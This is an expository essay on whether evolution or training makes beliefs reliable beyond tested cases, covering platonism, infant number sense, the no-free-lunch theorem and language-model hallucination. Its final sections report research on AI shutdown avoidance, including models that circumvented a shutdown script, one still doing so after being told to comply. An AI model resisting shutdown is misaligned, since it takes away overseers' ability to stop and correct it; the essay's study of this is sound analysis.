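Balaguer's own solution is to suppose that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. Any consistent theory would then be true of some objects, so mathematicians could be right just by avoiding contradictions. But this makes it very easy for a mathematical theory to be true, since two consistent theories that seemed to disagree would each be true of different objects. Balaguer would still have to explain how people recognise consistency, which is itself an abstract matter.

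### Katz's faculty of intuition

Jerrold Katz proposed that evolution provides the missing explanation. Peter Carruthers calls this perhaps the most plausible attempt to combine platonism with inborn knowledge, but argues against it in *Evolutionary Nativism and A Priori Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Human Knowledge and Human Nature* (1992).

According to Katz, people inherit a faculty of intuition whose structure mirrors that of the abstract realm. They use it to build mental representations of numbers and other abstract objects, and by manipulating these representations they come to see what must be true of the objects. Numbers have no influence on the faculty. The beliefs come from its inherited structure and are true because that structure matches the abstract realm. The proposal leaves room for proof and discovery, which a fixed stock of inborn beliefs would not.

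Carruthers is an empiricist, but he accepts that knowledge can be inborn. He counts a true belief as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, and natural selection can be a reliable process. If people inherit true beliefs about one another's psychology because such beliefs helped their ancestors, they know those things without having learned them. Katz's proposal therefore depends on whether selection would reliably produce a faculty that forms true beliefs about abstract objects.

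The first difficulty is timing. Developed mathematics is only a few thousand years old, and it began long after humans had spread around the world. Yet people from cultures without arithmetic learn it quite easily, which also counts against Wallace's claim that the ability is rare. If mathematical knowledge itself were inborn, it would have had to evolve separately in many populations at about the same time.

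A platonist could reply that only logic is inborn, since every human community has needed it for planning. But mathematics would then have to be derivable from logic, and few philosophers think that it is. Noam Chomsky suggested that people may instead have constructed a system of numbers using a feature of grammar, which lets them repeat some constructions without limit, as in "A and B and C and so on". Carruthers thinks that this cannot help a platonist, who holds that people discover mathematical truths instead of constructing them. If a distant planet happened to resemble Earth, a person with accurate beliefs about Earth still wouldn't know anything about that planet unless they had reason to think the two were alike. Similarly, a resemblance between grammar and arithmetic would not turn knowledge of grammar into knowledge of numbers.

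### The survival-value objection

Carruthers's main objection is that the properties of abstract objects could not have affected survival. Nobody can eat a number or be poisoned by one, and nobody was ever eaten by a tiger because they were ignorant of a number. He asks why selection should then have favoured true beliefs about abstract objects.

The obvious reply is that arithmetic is useful. Carruthers gives the example of a family that needs 6 kilos of rice a day for a 150-day winter. If they don't realise that they need 900 kilos, they may starve. The philosopher Richard Joyce argued similarly in 2006 that we cannot understand how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 might have helped our ancestors unless we assume the belief is true.

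Carruthers answers that the family needs to know about rice. If they want one parcel for each of 150 days, and each parcel moves the needle of the scales to "6 kilos", then they must collect enough rice to move the needle to "900 kilos". This is a fact about how physical things behave when people combine and divide them. A family that knew this fact would survive the winter even if it had false beliefs, or none, about the abstract objects 6, 150 and 900.

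Selection may well have produced reliable beliefs about how physical things combine. Carruthers says that where the content of a belief goes beyond this, selection is just as likely to produce a false belief as a true one. That is too strong, because if selection doesn't favour the truth about some matter, the chance of a true belief depends on whatever else shaped the faculty that produces it, and there is no reason for that chance to be exactly one half. His argument shows only that usefulness alone does not explain why beliefs about numbers would be true.

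Carruthers also imagines a world in which putting two apples and two pears in a lunch box makes a fifth piece of fruit appear. Selection there might favour people who found "2 + 2 = 5" obvious. He asks how we know that we are not in the same position. Perhaps 2 + 2 is 5 in the abstract realm, and "2 + 2 = 4" seems obvious to us only because it describes how fruit behaves in our world. Anyone who objects that 2 + 2 would still be 4 in the imaginary world, and that people there would just have to allow for an extra piece of fruit, is relying on the intuition that Carruthers is questioning.

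### What Carruthers concedes

Carruthers then concedes that we could have *first-order* knowledge of the abstract realm, which is knowledge of facts such as 2 + 2 = 4. Suppose selection gave us a faculty of intuition because that faculty was right about the structure of the physical world, and suppose the physical and abstract realms do correspond in structure. Selection would then reliably produce true beliefs about the abstract realm, and by Carruthers's own standard these would be knowledge.

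But the appeal to evolution gives no reason to think that the abstract and physical realms correspond. We cannot show that they do by pointing out that 2 + 2 = 4 is true of numbers as well as of fruit, because the question is whether our intuitions about numbers are accurate. So we would lack *second-order* knowledge, meaning that we would not know that we have knowledge of abstract objects. Carruthers thinks that the appeal to evolution leads only to scepticism about whether we have such knowledge. He concludes that we should reject platonism but keep arithmetic, because there are other accounts of what arithmetic is about.

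The concession is consistent with the example of the two planets, where a resemblance was not enough for knowledge, because the two cases differ in what the beliefs are about. A person's beliefs about Earth are not about the other planet, whereas Katz's faculty is supposed to produce beliefs about numbers. If the correspondence holds, those beliefs are true and a reliable process produced them, which is all Carruthers requires for knowledge. Someone who thinks knowledge must not depend on luck could still object that the correspondence might be a coincidence.

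The concession also limits what the objection can show. Selection was reliable about numbers only if the beliefs it favored tend to match the facts about them, and the evolutionary story neither supports nor rules out such a match. The objection therefore does not show that selection made us wrong about numbers, or even that it was unreliable about them.

### What if the mathematical facts had been different?

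A common test of whether a belief depends on the facts is to ask whether a person would still hold it if the facts were different. A swimmer who would believe a river was safe even if it were full of crocodiles is right only by luck when the river is safe. One might apply the same test to arithmetic and argue that selection would still have led us to believe that 2 + 2 was 4 even if it had been 5.

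Carruthers rejects this version of his own objection because mathematical truths are necessary, and we cannot make sense of supposing them to be different. The standard logical treatment of "if" sentences of this kind leads to a similar result. Under that treatment, we consider the possible situations in which the first part is true, choose those most like the actual world, and check whether the second part is true in them. There is no possible situation in which 2 + 2 is 5, so by convention every sentence that begins "If 2 + 2 had been 5" counts as true. Both "If 2 + 2 had been 5, we would still have believed that it was 4" and "If 2 + 2 had been 5, we would have believed that it was 5" are therefore true, and the test cannot show whether our belief depends on the facts.

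Justin Clarke-Doane nevertheless built an argument on such a supposition in 2012. *Numerical cognition and mathematical realism* (De Cruz, 2016) describes his example. One lion is hiding behind a bush, and a second behind another. An ancestor who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 runs away, while one who believes that 1 + 1 = 0 stays and gets eaten. Clarke-Doane then supposes that 1 + 1 really is 0 but the lions are just as before. The second ancestor's belief is now true, but the lions still eat her.

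The example relies on the fact that logic can describe the lions without mentioning numbers. If L*x* means that *x* is a lion behind one of the bushes, then "there are exactly two lions" becomes

∃*x* ∃*y* (L*x* ∧ L*y* ∧ *x* ≠ *y* ∧ ∀*z* (L*z* → *z* = *x* ∨ *z* = *y*)).

In words, there is a lion, there is another lion, and there are no others. This makes Carruthers's point about the rice precise, since the danger comes from the lions and the formula describes them completely. But Clarke-Doane's conclusion also requires that facts about numbers could change while the logical facts stayed the same, and a platonist can deny that this is intelligible. Carruthers doesn't need this assumption, because he asks only what reason we have to think that the two realms actually correspond.

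Beliefs about necessity raise a similar question. People believe that 2 + 2 is 4 and also that it could not have been anything else, but it is hard to see how the second belief would have helped their ancestors. Robert Nozick argued in *Invariances* (2001) that selection had little reason to equip people to detect what is true in all possible worlds, since their ancestors had to cope with only the actual one. He had suggested in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that selection could make a useful approximation seem self-evident. Euclid's geometry, for example, long seemed necessarily true of space, but modern physics treats it as only approximately true.

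Barry Stroud resisted the conclusion that belief in necessity is only a product of how our minds work. In *Engagement and Metaphysical Dissatisfaction* (2011), he argued that people cannot think about the world at all without beliefs about what must be so. Anyone who tried to show that those beliefs are illusions would have to rely on them. Stroud did not think this proves the beliefs true, because an indispensable belief can still be false.

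### The evidence for an inborn number sense

Carruthers and Clarke-Doane both base their arguments on imagined ancestors. Psychologists have studied how humans and other animals handle quantities before anyone teaches them to, and the evidence suggests two separate abilities.

The first ability is quick and exact but works only for up to three or four things. Newborn babies can tell two objects from three. The second ability works for larger collections but is only approximate, and how well it distinguishes two collections depends on the ratio of their sizes. Six-month-old babies can tell 8 things from 16 but not from 12. Mosquitofish, which are safer in larger groups, join a group of 8 rather than a group of 4, even when researchers control for the fish's density and the space they take up. De Cruz reports that mosquitofish still choose the larger group when they can see only one fish at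 a time.

Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-olds a puppet, hid it behind a screen, and let them see her place a second puppet behind the screen. When she removed the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one puppet than if there were two. Infants who saw one of two puppets being taken away looked longer if two remained. Because infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect, Wynn concluded that they could do simple addition and subtraction.

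De Cruz and De Smedt (2010) review the objections to this in *The Innateness Hypothesis and Mathematical Concepts*. The most promising was that infants simply prefer what is familiar, since those in the addition test had first seen one puppet and those in the subtraction test had first seen two. Cohen and Marks tested this in 2002 by showing outcomes from 0 to 3. Infants looked much longer at the familiar wrong answer than at the other wrong answers, as the objection predicts. But in 2004 Kobayashi and colleagues first showed infants one, two or three dolls, so that no number was especially familiar. The infants then saw one doll land with a thud and heard a second thud from behind a screen, and they still looked longer when the screen revealed only one doll. De Cruz and De Smedt concluded that no rival explanation accounted for all the results.

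It is less clear that the ability is inborn. De Cruz and De Smedt point out that five-month-olds can barely grasp objects and cannot let go of them at will, so they cannot have learned addition by putting things together. But infants that age have been awake for more than a thousand hours and might have learned it by watching. De Cruz and De Smedt do not rule out a future explanation of that kind.

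Even if these abilities are inborn, they fall far short of arithmetic. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong wrote in 2006 that people evolved to believe that 2 + 3 = 5 because those who believed the sum was 4 would not have survived. De Cruz replies that without counting, a person would not know whether the answer was 4, 5 or even 8, only that it was not 100. The calculation in Carruthers's rice example is therefore well beyond anything selection gave us. De Cruz suggests that larger numbers were not worth representing exactly, because the difference between 1 and 2 apples matters much more to an animal than the difference between 10 and 11.

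### Núñez's criticism

Núñez, in *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (2017), argues that these abilities are not about numbers. The number seven is categorically different from six and eight, can be combined with other numbers to give exact results, and has a symbol. The inborn abilities do not have all these features, so Núñez proposes calling them *quantical* and reserving "numerical" for exact, symbolic thinking. He compares arithmetic to snowboarding, which depends on an evolved sense of balance. That dependence does not make balance an early form of snowboarding or mean that humans evolved to snowboard.

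Núñez's best evidence comes from languages. A survey of 189 Aboriginal Australian languages found that 139 had number words only up to three or four, and another 21 stopped at five. When naming collections of dots, speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language, used the same expression more than 90 per cent of the time only for one and two. Wallace had reported similar facts about counting and inferred a cause outside natural selection. Núñez also looks outside natural selection, but to an ordinary cause, culture, which provides symbols, teaching and reasons to want exact quantities, such as keeping accounts.

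Núñez also doubts how much experiments on trained animals can show. Teaching a monkey to match quantities can take more than four months and 20,000 trials, and even then it may distinguish collections in a ratio of 3 to 4 only 75 per cent of the time. This criticism does not apply to the newborn babies or the untrained mosquitofish, and Núñez accepts that many animals can distinguish quantities without training.

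If he is right, selection did not directly test exact arithmetic, even as applied to rice. People developed it later and checked it against sheep, grain and debts. This explains well why arithmetic works for physical things, but it does not weaken the survival-value objection, because merchants had no more contact with abstract objects than their ancestors did.

### Whether number sense supports realism about numbers

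De Cruz thinks the evidence favours *realism*, the view that numbers exist independently of our minds. She accepts that the exact ability for small collections fits the logical formula about the lions and needs no numbers. But animals cannot keep track of "an object, and another, and another" beyond three or four, so they must be responding to something else when they compare larger groups. Some neurons in monkeys' brains respond most strongly to 4 items, whatever their size or shape, and more weakly to nearby quantities. Scientists explain such results by saying that the brain represents number. De Cruz argues that the ability is best explained as tracking properties of numbers.

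De Cruz illustrates this with a Serengeti experiment in which researchers played recordings of unfamiliar lions roaring. When three voices were roaring, the chance that any lioness would approach was about one half if four members of the pride were present, and close to 1 if seven were. She says the fact that 7 is much greater than 3 helps explain this, although that fact has no effects of its own. Similarly, geometry explains why a square peg will not fit into a round hole as wide as the peg's side, although the physical cause is that the overlapping parts are solid.

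An opponent can accept this explanation but deny that it is about abstract objects. "The pride outnumbers the intruders" means that each intruder could be paired with a lioness and some lionesses would be left over, which is a fact about lions. The lioness's brain may detect that fact approximately without representing any logical formula. We therefore can't tell from the mechanism alone whether it tracks abstract numbers or only facts about lions. De Cruz doesn't claim that her argument is decisive, but she challenges those who deny the existence of numbers to explain the evidence in their own terms.

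Her account of what numbers are bears more directly on Carruthers's objection. She adopts Stewart Shapiro's view that a number is a position in a structure, much as goalkeeper is a position in a football team. Any three objects are an instance of the 3-pattern, and people can learn about the pattern from its instances. On this view, small numbers correspond to physical collections because the collections are instances of the structure that arithmetic describes.

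The structure of the natural numbers is infinite, and nobody has encountered an infinite collection. According to De Cruz, children learn the meanings of "one", "two" and "three" in that order, then infer that the next word in the counting sequence goes with adding one more thing. This inference takes them past the quantities they can recognise at a glance, and experience confirms it as far as they count. But the belief that there are infinitely many primes goes beyond any collection anyone could count.

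## Can accuracy on tested cases extend to untested ones?

People believe there are infinitely many primes because of a proof, which uses rules of reasoning they also apply to everyday matters. The belief may therefore be accurate because those rules are reliable, even if selection tested them only on predators and food. This would be a *by-product explanation*, which explains a trait as a side effect of something else that selection or reward favoured. It succeeds only if whatever makes a system right about tested cases also tends to make it right about untested ones.

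A proof also needs premises, and reasoning cannot guarantee that they are true. The question here is only whether the reasoning itself can be trusted on cases so different from those that shaped it.

### Schechter's explanation of reliability about logic

In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, Schechter asks why people's considered beliefs about logic are mostly true. Two examples of logical truths are "every walrus is a walrus" and the slightly more complicated "if both A and if A then B, then B." The puzzle resembles Field's challenge about numbers but does not depend on abstract objects. Schechter thinks it arises wherever the facts are independent of us and we do not learn them through any kind of perception.

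He first traces these beliefs to reasoning. To see that the more complicated sentence is true, a person supposes that A is true and that B is true if A is, then concludes that B is true. People are right about logical truths because the rules they use in such reasoning never lead from truths to a falsehood.

Schechter then separates the question of how this mechanism works from how people came to have a reliable one. An account of how the eye and brain produce accurate beliefs about nearby objects would not explain why humans have such good eyes. In logic, it is easy to explain how the mechanism works, because it applies rules that necessarily preserve truth. It needs no contact with logical facts, whereas the eye needs light from the object. The difficult part is explaining how people came to have reliable rules.

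Schechter looks for an explanation in which people have their rules of inference because those rules are reliable. An explanation of why people have the rules would not be enough if it left out their reliability. Suppose a historical accident led people to infer B from A and "if A then B". That rule is necessarily reliable, but its reliability would not have contributed to people adopting it, so it would still seem a coincidence that they ended up with a good rule.

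Natural selection could provide one. If an animal believes that a predator is in one of two groves and then learns that the second is empty, it benefits from concluding that the predator is in the first. Schechter argues that deduction is useful because it puts information into a more usable form, even though a valid conclusion contains no information that was not already in the premises. Someone who believes that a glass of water is either here or over there, and also that it is not here, will not walk over there until they put the two beliefs together. He suggests that this matters most in long-term planning, which combines information from many sources. Mistakes in planning are harmful and there is usually time to think, so a slow but accurate mechanism is worth having.

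### Generality, complexity and necessity

So far this explains only why people reason well about matters that affected their ancestors' survival. Human reasoning seems to be reliable far beyond those matters. It works on any subject, including the geology of Mars and how to make a cheese soufflé, and on propositions much more complex than any that early humans needed. Its rules would also preserve truth in every possible world, including those in which our ancestors never had to survive.

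One response is to deny that our reliability extends so far. Schechter thinks this denial conflicts with the success of projects such as putting astronauts on the Moon. The denial may also undermine itself, because anyone who argued that human reasoning is unreliable outside the subjects our ancestors had to reason about would be relying on reasoning outside those subjects.

His own answer is that selection favoured rules that preserved truth in a limited range of cases, but also favoured rules that took little memory and computation. Rules that work everywhere are a good way to meet both demands. For example, one rule lets a person infer A from "A or B" and "not B". A version that applied only to predators, or only to short sentences, would need an extra condition, which the brain would have to store and check each time with no benefit to our ancestors.

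The same reasoning applies to concepts. Instead of the general concept "or", a creature could have a special concept "blue-or-green", and instead of "not" it could have "un-chaired" for places without chairs. But each new concept it acquired would require many more of these combinations, so a few general logical concepts take fewer resources. Schechter calls our reliability about logic "a byproduct of a byproduct" because it comes from the general reliability of our reasoning, which comes from selection for a mechanism that used few resources and was accurate where accuracy mattered.

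Schechter claims only to have shown that an evolutionary explanation is possible. He leaves it to scientists to find out how genes encode the mechanism and what animals with a partial version of it were like. His premise about the resources a brain needs for each rule is also informal. It seems plausible that a restricted rule would be more complicated than an unrestricted one, but he doesn't measure the resources needed for either.

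### Would a by-product be true only by accident?

Carruthers, who argued that evolution gives no reason to trust intuitions about abstract objects, discusses by-products in an earlier chapter of the same book, *The Case for Innate Knowledge*. He argues that inborn beliefs would usually be at least roughly true, because actions based on wholly false beliefs succeed only by luck, and luck does not last over evolutionary time. He then considers the objection that if an inborn belief were a by-product of some other useful trait, there would be no particular reason to expect it to be true. Even if it were true, the process that produced it would have made it true only by accident, so it would not count as knowledge.

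Carruthers rejects the objection because nobody had offered a concrete proposal. He finds it hard to see how an inborn belief could be a by-product unless its truth also made it useful. Schechter has since offered a concrete proposal, but it is about rules of reasoning, not beliefs, and it leads to the opposite conclusion about by-products.

Schechter agrees that some by-products would be reliable only by accident. In his example, large ears helped our ancestors to hear predators, and the genes for large ears also produced a rule of inference. Those genes would have spread just as well if the rule had been invalid. In Schechter's own account, people have rules that work generally because selection favoured rules that worked in a narrower range. A valid rule works for both predators and primes for the same reason, which is that its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true.

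This is a good answer to the charge of accident in the case of logic. But Schechter says only that limited reliability and general reliability are closely tied, and some methods that were reliable in the tested cases fail outside them. Papineau gives a well-known example in *The Evolution of Knowledge*. One per cent of people like you have a certain cancer, and a test detects it in everyone who has it but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of those who don't. Out of 1,000 people, the 10 with the cancer test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 without it. If you test positive, the probability that you have the cancer is therefore 10/109, or about 9 per cent. Most people get such problems wrong, often because they ignore how rare the disease is.

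Psychologists commonly explain these errors as the result of quick methods that worked well enough in the circumstances in which humans evolved. If so, selection favoured these methods because they gave good answers, yet they don't extend to medical statistics. Calculating a probability exactly takes more effort than using a rule of thumb, so pressure to save effort favoured the less general method. Schechter's explanation works for logic because there the fully general rule also seems to be the one that takes little effort. Pressure to save effort can therefore lead a system either towards the truth about untested matters or away from it.

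People also make mistakes in logic itself. In another of Papineau's puzzles, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and four cards show *t*, 4, 3 and *e*. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test whether every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is *e* and 3, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose differently. Schechter thinks such errors are mostly lapses in applying sound rules. Papineau thinks a faulty underlying ability explains them better. If Papineau is right, there is less inborn reliability to explain, and much of the accuracy people do achieve must come from learning.

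### Selection can build a learner

Papineau asks how a species that does so badly on these puzzles could send a man to the Moon. He answers that people can notice when a way of forming beliefs leads them wrong, then look for a better one and practise it. He counts written records, court procedures and arithmetic as results of this process. It requires the ability to reason from ends to means and the ability to distinguish true beliefs from false ones, both of which evolved largely for other reasons. Children can distinguish true beliefs from false ones by about the age of four. When told that Sally's mother moved Sally's sweets from the basket to the drawer while Sally was away, they correctly predict that Sally will look in the basket.

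Papineau illustrates what this second ability adds with an animal that lacks it. The animal shakes certain trees when it wants fruit, and it throws things at bears to drive them off. Both habits contain information about what leads to what, but the animal cannot combine that information. If a bear approached and there was nothing to throw, the animal would not think to shake a tree and throw the fruit. A creature that can combine such information can reach a correct conclusion about an action that neither it nor its ancestors ever tried.

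This example raises a difficulty for Schechter's claim that general rules require the fewest resources. The animal's information about trees and bears is restricted from the start, and making it general would require something extra in the brain. Papineau argues that the results of reasoning could not have controlled behaviour without at least some genetic change. Schechter's claim may therefore hold only for a creature that already has a general way of reasoning. He has to explain separately how it came to reason this way, and he does so by appealing to planning and to the other uses of logical concepts.

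Papineau also suggests that selection may have made people want truth for its own sake. Early humans may not have realised that true beliefs would help them get what they wanted. Animals similarly evolved desires for food, warmth and sex without needing to understand how these are connected with reproduction. A desire for truth would have been useful in the same way, and it would have extended to questions with no practical use. Papineau cites research into the origin of the universe and abstract metaphysics as evidence, though he accepts that culture might explain such research instead. His proposal explains why people investigate matters that never affected survival, but whether they get the right answers depends on their methods.

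A simulated evolution experiment shows in more detail how selection can produce a learner that doesn't need rewards. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) evolved populations of 100 small neural networks for 1,500 generations. Each network controlled an agent that had ten steps to get as close as possible to a target on a flat surface. The agent could see the target, but the researchers had rotated its view by a random angle, so a target that appeared to be on the left might really be straight ahead. The agent had 50 attempts to learn to handle each rotation. After each attempt, an ordinary reinforcement-learning program could adjust the network using a reward of 1 minus the remaining distance. The networks could also evolve a second way of learning, in which their own activity changed the strength of their connections without access to the reward.

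Learning from reward appeared within a few generations. The second process then gradually took over, and learning from reward had disappeared by the end of the run that the researchers analysed most closely. The final agent achieved an average reward above 0.9 within five attempts, whereas the standard reinforcement-learning program needed more than 3,000 attempts to learn the task. Early agents set off in random directions, while later ones all started in a similar direction and then curved towards the target, apparently using the first steps to find out how their view was rotated.

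During its lifetime, the final agent learned only from observations that carried no reward. But evolution had selected its ancestors for getting close to the target, so handling the rotation was always rewarded at the level of the population. Each new angle was an untested case of a problem its ancestors had faced many times. Rewards were also necessary at the beginning. When Arnold and colleagues left out reinforcement learning, the networks had learned nothing useful after 1,500 generations. The simulation also used mutations that copied the results of a parent's learning, which the researchers admit is biologically unrealistic.

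Real animals can learn without reward too. Arnold and colleagues cite a 1930 experiment in which rats learned their way around a maze before they received any reward there. They also describe how such learning depends on built-in assumptions. Rats that became sick after experiencing a flavour, a sound and a light together associated the sickness with the flavour. The assumption that sickness comes from something they swallowed serves rats well because food is much more likely to make them sick than a flashing light is. It would mislead them in a world where lights made animals sick. Every learner that goes beyond its observations needs some such assumption.

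### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose that every input has one of two labels, and that a learner sees the labels of some inputs and has to predict the rest. The *no-free-lunch theorem* states that all learners are equally accurate on the unseen inputs when averaged over every possible labelling. With two labels, that average is 50 per cent because, for any unseen input, half of the labellings that fit the training data give it one label and half give it the other.

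A small example shows how a learner can still do better than chance. The true rule labels each of the eight three-bit strings, from 000 to 111, with its first bit. The learner sees the correct labels of 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. Each of the three untested strings could be labeled 0 or 1, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit the labels the learner has seen.

If the learner gives these eight rules equal weight, it has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with the first-bit rule on the string 011, because four of the rules label it 0, as the first-bit rule does, and four label it 1. The chance is the same for 110 and 111. The learner's perfect record on the five tested strings does not improve its chances on these three.

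Now suppose the learner has an inductive bias towards simple rules. Before training, it gives a weight of 1/4 to the first-bit rule and 1/64 to each of the other seven. The eight weights add up to 16/64 + 7/64 = 23/64. On any untested string, three of the other rules agree with the first-bit rule, and the weights of these four rules add up to 16/64 + 3/64 = 19/64. The chance of agreement with the first-bit rule is therefore 19/23, or about 83 per cent. The two learners saw the same data and did equally well on it, so the improvement comes entirely from the bias.

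The bias does harm if the truth has exceptions. Suppose that the real label of 111 is 0, while every other string's label matches its first bit. The training data are the same as before, so the learner makes the same predictions. It still has an 83 per cent chance of being right about 011 and 110, but only a 4/23 chance, or about 17 per cent, for 111. Its average accuracy on the three untested strings falls to 61 per cent, and more exceptions would lower it further.

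| Exceptions among the three untested strings | Number of such rules | Accuracy with equal weights | Accuracy with a bias towards the first-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 83% |
| One | 3 | 50% | 61% |
| Two | 3 | 50% | 39% |
| Three | 1 | 50% | 17% |
| Average over all eight rules | | 50% | 50% |

The last row illustrates the no-free-lunch theorem. A preference for simple rules improves accuracy in worlds where simple rules tend to be true and reduces it just as much, on average, in worlds where they don't. The learner can't tell from the five labelled strings which kind of world it is in. This can matter in practice. If the evaluator made no mistakes in the training data, an evaluation simulator, which gives the answers its evaluator would judge correct, fits that data as well as a truthful system does.

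Schechter's argument has the same form as the example. Rules without exceptions are easier to store, so an animal is biased towards them, and the laws of logic have no exceptions. This bias explains why the animal uses the general rule, but its accuracy extends to cases that selection never tested only if the rule is true in those cases too.

### Do neural networks prefer simple rules?

Large neural networks can represent so many different rules that one might expect them to behave like the learner that gives every rule equal weight. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this on a larger version of the three-bit problem. They used seven-bit strings, which gave 128 inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules. They measured a rule's complexity by listing its 128 labels in order and calculating how far a standard method could compress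 the list.

They first examined untrained networks, setting a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recording which rule it computed each time. Simple rules came up far more often than complex ones, and a rule's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity increased. The researchers could weaken this bias toward simple rules by drawing the random parameters from a wider range, which let them test whether it was responsible for the networks' success.

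They then trained networks until they labelled 64 of the inputs perfectly, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit the training half. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance. When the true rule was simple, networks with the normal bias made significantly fewer errors than networks with the weakened bias. Both kinds of network did poorly when the rule was very complex.

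The weakened bias still made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule, but it was not strong enough. The number of rules roughly doubles with each additional unit of complexity, so each rule's probability has to halve to keep the complex ones from dominating. The fall in probability roughly offset the growth in number in the normal networks but not in the weakened ones, where training usually ended with a rule more complex than the true one. The normal networks tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one, like a learner that misses the exception at 111.

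In this analysis, training only eliminates rules that fail to fit the data. The remaining rules all fit it equally well, so any difference in their probability must come from how likely the network was to produce each one before training. When Mingard and colleagues combined those initial probabilities with how well rules of each complexity fit the data, they could predict the main features of what the trained networks learned. The training signal therefore explains why a network is right about the inputs it was trained on. Its accuracy on other inputs also depends on the network's design and on how simple the true rule is.

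Like the rats' assumption about flavours, the design is a product of earlier selection. Engineers try many designs and keep those that do well on examples held back from training, which in effect selects for a useful bias. But they can only test designs on examples whose answers somebody knows. The experiment is also very different from the case of language models. In the experiment, a rule is simple in a clearly defined sense if its list of 128 labels compresses well, but it is much less clear what counts as a simple rule for a model that answers questions about history or ethics.

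### Facts that follow no rule

A preference for simple rules doesn't help when there is no rule to find. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. A person's name doesn't indicate when they were born, so learning a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out another person's. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns, and models rarely make spelling mistakes.

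To obtain a general bound, Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. We can use a language model to take this test by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The share of errors in the text that the model produces is then at least

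2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where *m* is the share of test statements that the model misclassifies, |*V*| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies. The researchers argue that prediction training tends to make δ small.

For birthdays that never appeared in training, the model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, so *m* is about one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the bound is 1 − 1/364 − δ, or about 99.7 per cent when δ is close to 0. A model that spread its guesses evenly over the year would be wrong 364 times out of 365, almost exactly the bound.

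The facts that appear only once in a model's training data can be used to estimate how often it will face such cases. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only on prediction to get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. This works because, when many items in a sample turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. If a fifth of the observations in a large sample are of things seen only once, about a fifth of new observations will be of things not seen before.

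Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contrasts arbitrary facts with facts that can be worked out systematically. *Innovation* (2026) restates that result and notes that one of its bounds gives no information once the training text is large enough compared with the number of possible unseen statements.

These bounds apply to errors in what a model writes, which it can avoid by not guessing. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a false birthday, although it would be useless for predicting text. A model could also have a weaker accurate belief by giving each date a probability of about 1/365, but it could have a true belief about the particular date only by luck. Kalai and colleagues blame later training and testing for models' continued guessing. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing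 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

### Does training constrain behaviour in new situations?

Most questions people care about fall somewhere between logic, which is orderly, and birthdays, which are arbitrary. Researchers disagree about how much training settles in such cases, and one dispute is about whether AI agents would let people turn them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They suppose that an agent learns to assign values to situations, and that these values lead it to act perfectly in every situation it met during training. Training doesn't fix the values of situations the agent never met, so they treat all assignments that fit the training as equally likely.

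They then imagine an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or move to other states that it has also never visited. If an assignment of values makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the value of being shut down with that of a state the agent can keep returning to produces a new assignment that fits the training equally well. Under the new assignment, the agent prefers to avoid shutdown if it gives enough weight to the distant future. The more states of this kind there are, the smaller the share of assignments that favour shutdown, so the agent will very probably avoid it.

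Thorstad objects to the assumption that all the assignments are equally likely. In his example, someone comes across a pet albino snake left unattended. A decent person walks away, even though they have never been in this situation and could steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children. Under the assumption, an agent's chance of walking away would be at most one half, and would shrink with every further option. Thorstad argues that current models learn what theft is and apply it to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. He accepts that models do not always perform well outside their training.

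Krakovna and Kramar's agent gives equal weight to every rule. The results of Mingard and colleagues are good evidence that neural networks do not learn this way, at least on small problems, so Thorstad is right to reject the assumption for them. But this alone does not show that a trained agent would accept being shut down, because a bias towards some rules helps only if it favours the rule the developers intended. In the snake example this is easy, because almost any sensible rule about theft ignores the animal's colour. An agent trained to be useful, by contrast, might have learned either to do what people ask or to finish its task, and both rules lead to the same behaviour until someone wants to stop the agent halfway.

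An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, created that conflict. Models worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of the thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad finds the original behaviour unsurprising because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that the shutdown mattered. He also cites a Google DeepMind follow-up in which clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.

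The behavior of the three models in the original experiment clearly did not come from a random choice among the rules that fit their training. They behaved much alike without the instruction, but Grok 4 responded very differently when the instruction was added. Their earlier similarity did not predict this difference, which the researchers discovered by testing the case directly. Thorstad thinks it reasonable to give agents more experience of shutdown requests during training, which would make such requests a tested case.

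## What have experiments found trained models to know beyond what they were scored on?

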